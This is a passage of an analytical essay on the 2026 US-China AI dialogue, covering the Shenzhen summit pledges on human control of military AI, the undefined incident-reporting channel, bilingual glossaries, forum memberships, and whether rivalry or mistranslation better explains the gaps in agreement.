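Wang thinks the main unresolved question is who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and says China does not want one side to define it alone. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, gives a more detailed agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What Will the US and China Discuss in Their November AI Dialogue?"). It proposes that the two governments define "major risk" and serious loss of control, then settle which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what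 happens if a government fails to report one. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been very short and that both countries planned to take up specific problems in November.

### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In a speech nine days earlier, Bessent had said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

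Trump and Xi settled very little of this in public. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Trump told NBC they both favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition". If Xi did agree to the phrase, they agreed on little more than the wording, since nobody had said what it covered.

Bessent announced a more specific result the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) contains two versions of it from the same interview. In one, humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The difference matters for autonomous weapons, because a drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle by itself would violate the broad version but might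 not violate the narrow one.

The Chinese readout does not mention a military pledge. In it, Xi calls on the two countries to guard against AI *anquan* risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. Xi may have accepted Bessent's version in private, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a promise about weapons. Udinmwen (2026) wrote on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

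The evidence for an earlier agreement is stronger. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their readouts. A comparison should therefore record Lima as an agreement between two governments, and the Shenzhen pledge as an American account of an agreement. The Lima wording also avoids most problems of definition because it concerns a decision rather than a technology, so officials can disagree about what counts as AI and still know whether a person decided to launch a nuclear weapon.

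The Shenzhen readout does not mention the incident channel either. Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that officials had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The readout does not report a session of the AI dialogue, though one was due that month. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

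News reports of the meeting can also create a false difference. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) renders Xi's one mention of *anquan* as "safety" in the headline and "security risks" in the summary.

### Shared glossaries

A glossary can help expose false agreements, where parties use the same word with different definitions, and false conflicts, where they use different words with the same definition.

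Nuclear negotiators were the first to try shared glossaries. American and Chinese scientific bodies published an English–Chinese glossary of about a thousand nuclear security terms in 2008. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) followed in 2015 with a glossary of key nuclear terms, in work led by China. One reason for such projects is the Chinese word *weishe* (威慑), usually translated as "deterrence". Deterrence normally means discouraging an opponent from acting, but in Chinese military writing *weishe* can also include forcing an opponent to act. An American who read that China sought "deterrence" could therefore underestimate what the writer meant.

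There is little evidence that the 2015 glossary changed any negotiation. The five governments could agree on it partly because they concentrated on fairly settled terms, and critics complained that it avoided the most disputed ideas. It probably helped interpreters and junior officials. Relations among the five worsened over the following decade, and nobody can tell whether they would have been worse without it.

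For AI, the main attempt is the set of parallel glossaries from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, which came out of their Track II dialogue, a series of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts that began in 2019. Participants had discussed how to keep AI from taking nuclear decisions well before Biden and Xi made their statement in Lima. This timing is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the dialogue influenced the statement, and even weaker evidence that the glossaries did. Neither leader had much reason to risk AI starting a nuclear war, so they might have agreed without the dialogue.

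The experts have also turned to the official talks. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports on a discussion at Brookings in October. A natural next step would be to test definitions on examples. Officials from each side could read the same 20 invented incidents and separately mark which ones they would report. If they agreed on 18, they could work on the remaining two. If they agreed on only ten, their shared definition of "incident" would be nearly useless, however carefully translated. Repeating the exercise after revising the glossary would give the first real measurement of whether it had helped.

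### Membership of wider forums

China and the United States also meet, or fail to meet, in larger bodies. Their membership affects whose vocabulary becomes standard.

| Body | Members | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 individual experts | Two experts, though the government voted against the appointments | Two experts |
| International network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Founding member | Not a founding member |
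| China's AI partnerships of July 2026 | 28 countries, mainly in the Global South | Not a partner | Organiser |

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel in August 2025 to assess evidence on AI. It appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no country can have more than two. The American members are the computer scientists Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. The Chinese members are Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a cloud computing specialist. The journalist Maria Ressa, from the Philippines, is also a member.

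The panel has a wider range of nationalities than most comparisons of AI policy, but its members do not speak for their governments. A researcher could not treat Palmer's views as American policy, especially since the American government opposed the appointments. The panel is better evidence of what scientists from different regions can agree on.

The safety institutes work more closely with their governments. Their network began in San Francisco in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members ran their joint multilingual tests without China. Language is a poor explanation for China's absence, since France, Japan and South Korea take part. Because China is outside the network, its institutions may develop different tests and different names for the same failure, which can create apparent disagreements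 where none exist. In December 2025 the members replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the network's name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", so a search for the word "safety" could now miss it.

China announced its partnerships at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington asked for talks because these partnerships made it fear losing ground. That account is flattering to China, and the Americans had other reasons to talk, such as cyberattacks.

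The 28 partners do not necessarily support China's views on AI safety. A government may join for cheap computing power, training or better relations with Beijing, and still disagree with China about political content or export controls. Only its own documents and votes could show whether it agrees. The network's members do not necessarily support the American position either, since almost all of them belong to the UN, whose General Assembly backed the scientific panel over American opposition.

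### Whether rival interests explain more

A sceptic would say that none of this vocabulary matters much. The two governments understand each other perfectly well and want different things.

The chip dispute supports the sceptical view that better translation would not settle some disagreements. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres. A glossary would not help here, because China understands what the rule does and objects to it. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes a consultant, George Chen, who thought farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chips. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could hold AI back, whereas China's government wants the UN to lead on such rules.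 Better translation would make this disagreement clearer but would not resolve it.

Weak institutions explain some of the remaining problems. The US Treasury, which is not a technical agency, leads the American side of the talks. On 8 October, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson referred the question to the department in charge without naming it, according to the news site Wallstreetcn. A communication channel also works only if both sides are willing to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister. China refused the call, although it understood what was being requested.

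However, rivalry cannot explain everything, because it was just as intense when the United States and China did agree. In early September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). China still joined the talks later that month and accepted the incident channel. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis. Rivals have more reason than friends to prevent accidental conflict, so their interests partly overlap there. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued its steps on crisis management.

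A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how the two explanations fit together. Suppose the governments discuss 100 issues and have compatible interests on 30. If they recognise this 70% of the time, they reach 21 real agreements and miss nine. On the other 70 issues they have no common ground, but their wording happens to match 10% of the time and they sign an agreement anyway. That adds seven false agreements, a quarter of the 28 they sign.

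Perfect understanding would raise the number of real agreements from 21 to 30 and remove the seven false ones. If rivalry eased instead, so that interests were compatible on 60 issues, and misreading stayed the same, the governments would reach 42 real agreements. In this example, easing rivalry adds more than twice as many real agreements as perfect understanding does. But misreading would then prevent 18 possible agreements instead of nine.

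The sceptic is probably right about the largest failures. Better translation would not end export controls or settle the dispute over global rules, and the Geneva talks would have been difficult even with matching delegations. Misreading matters more for the incident channel, where both governments seem to want the same thing but have not defined its central term. They may have left it undefined on purpose, so that each can decide case by case. Offering them a precise list of reportable incidents would test this. If they accepted the list, confusion was a real obstacle, but if they understood it and still refused, the sceptic's explanation is better.
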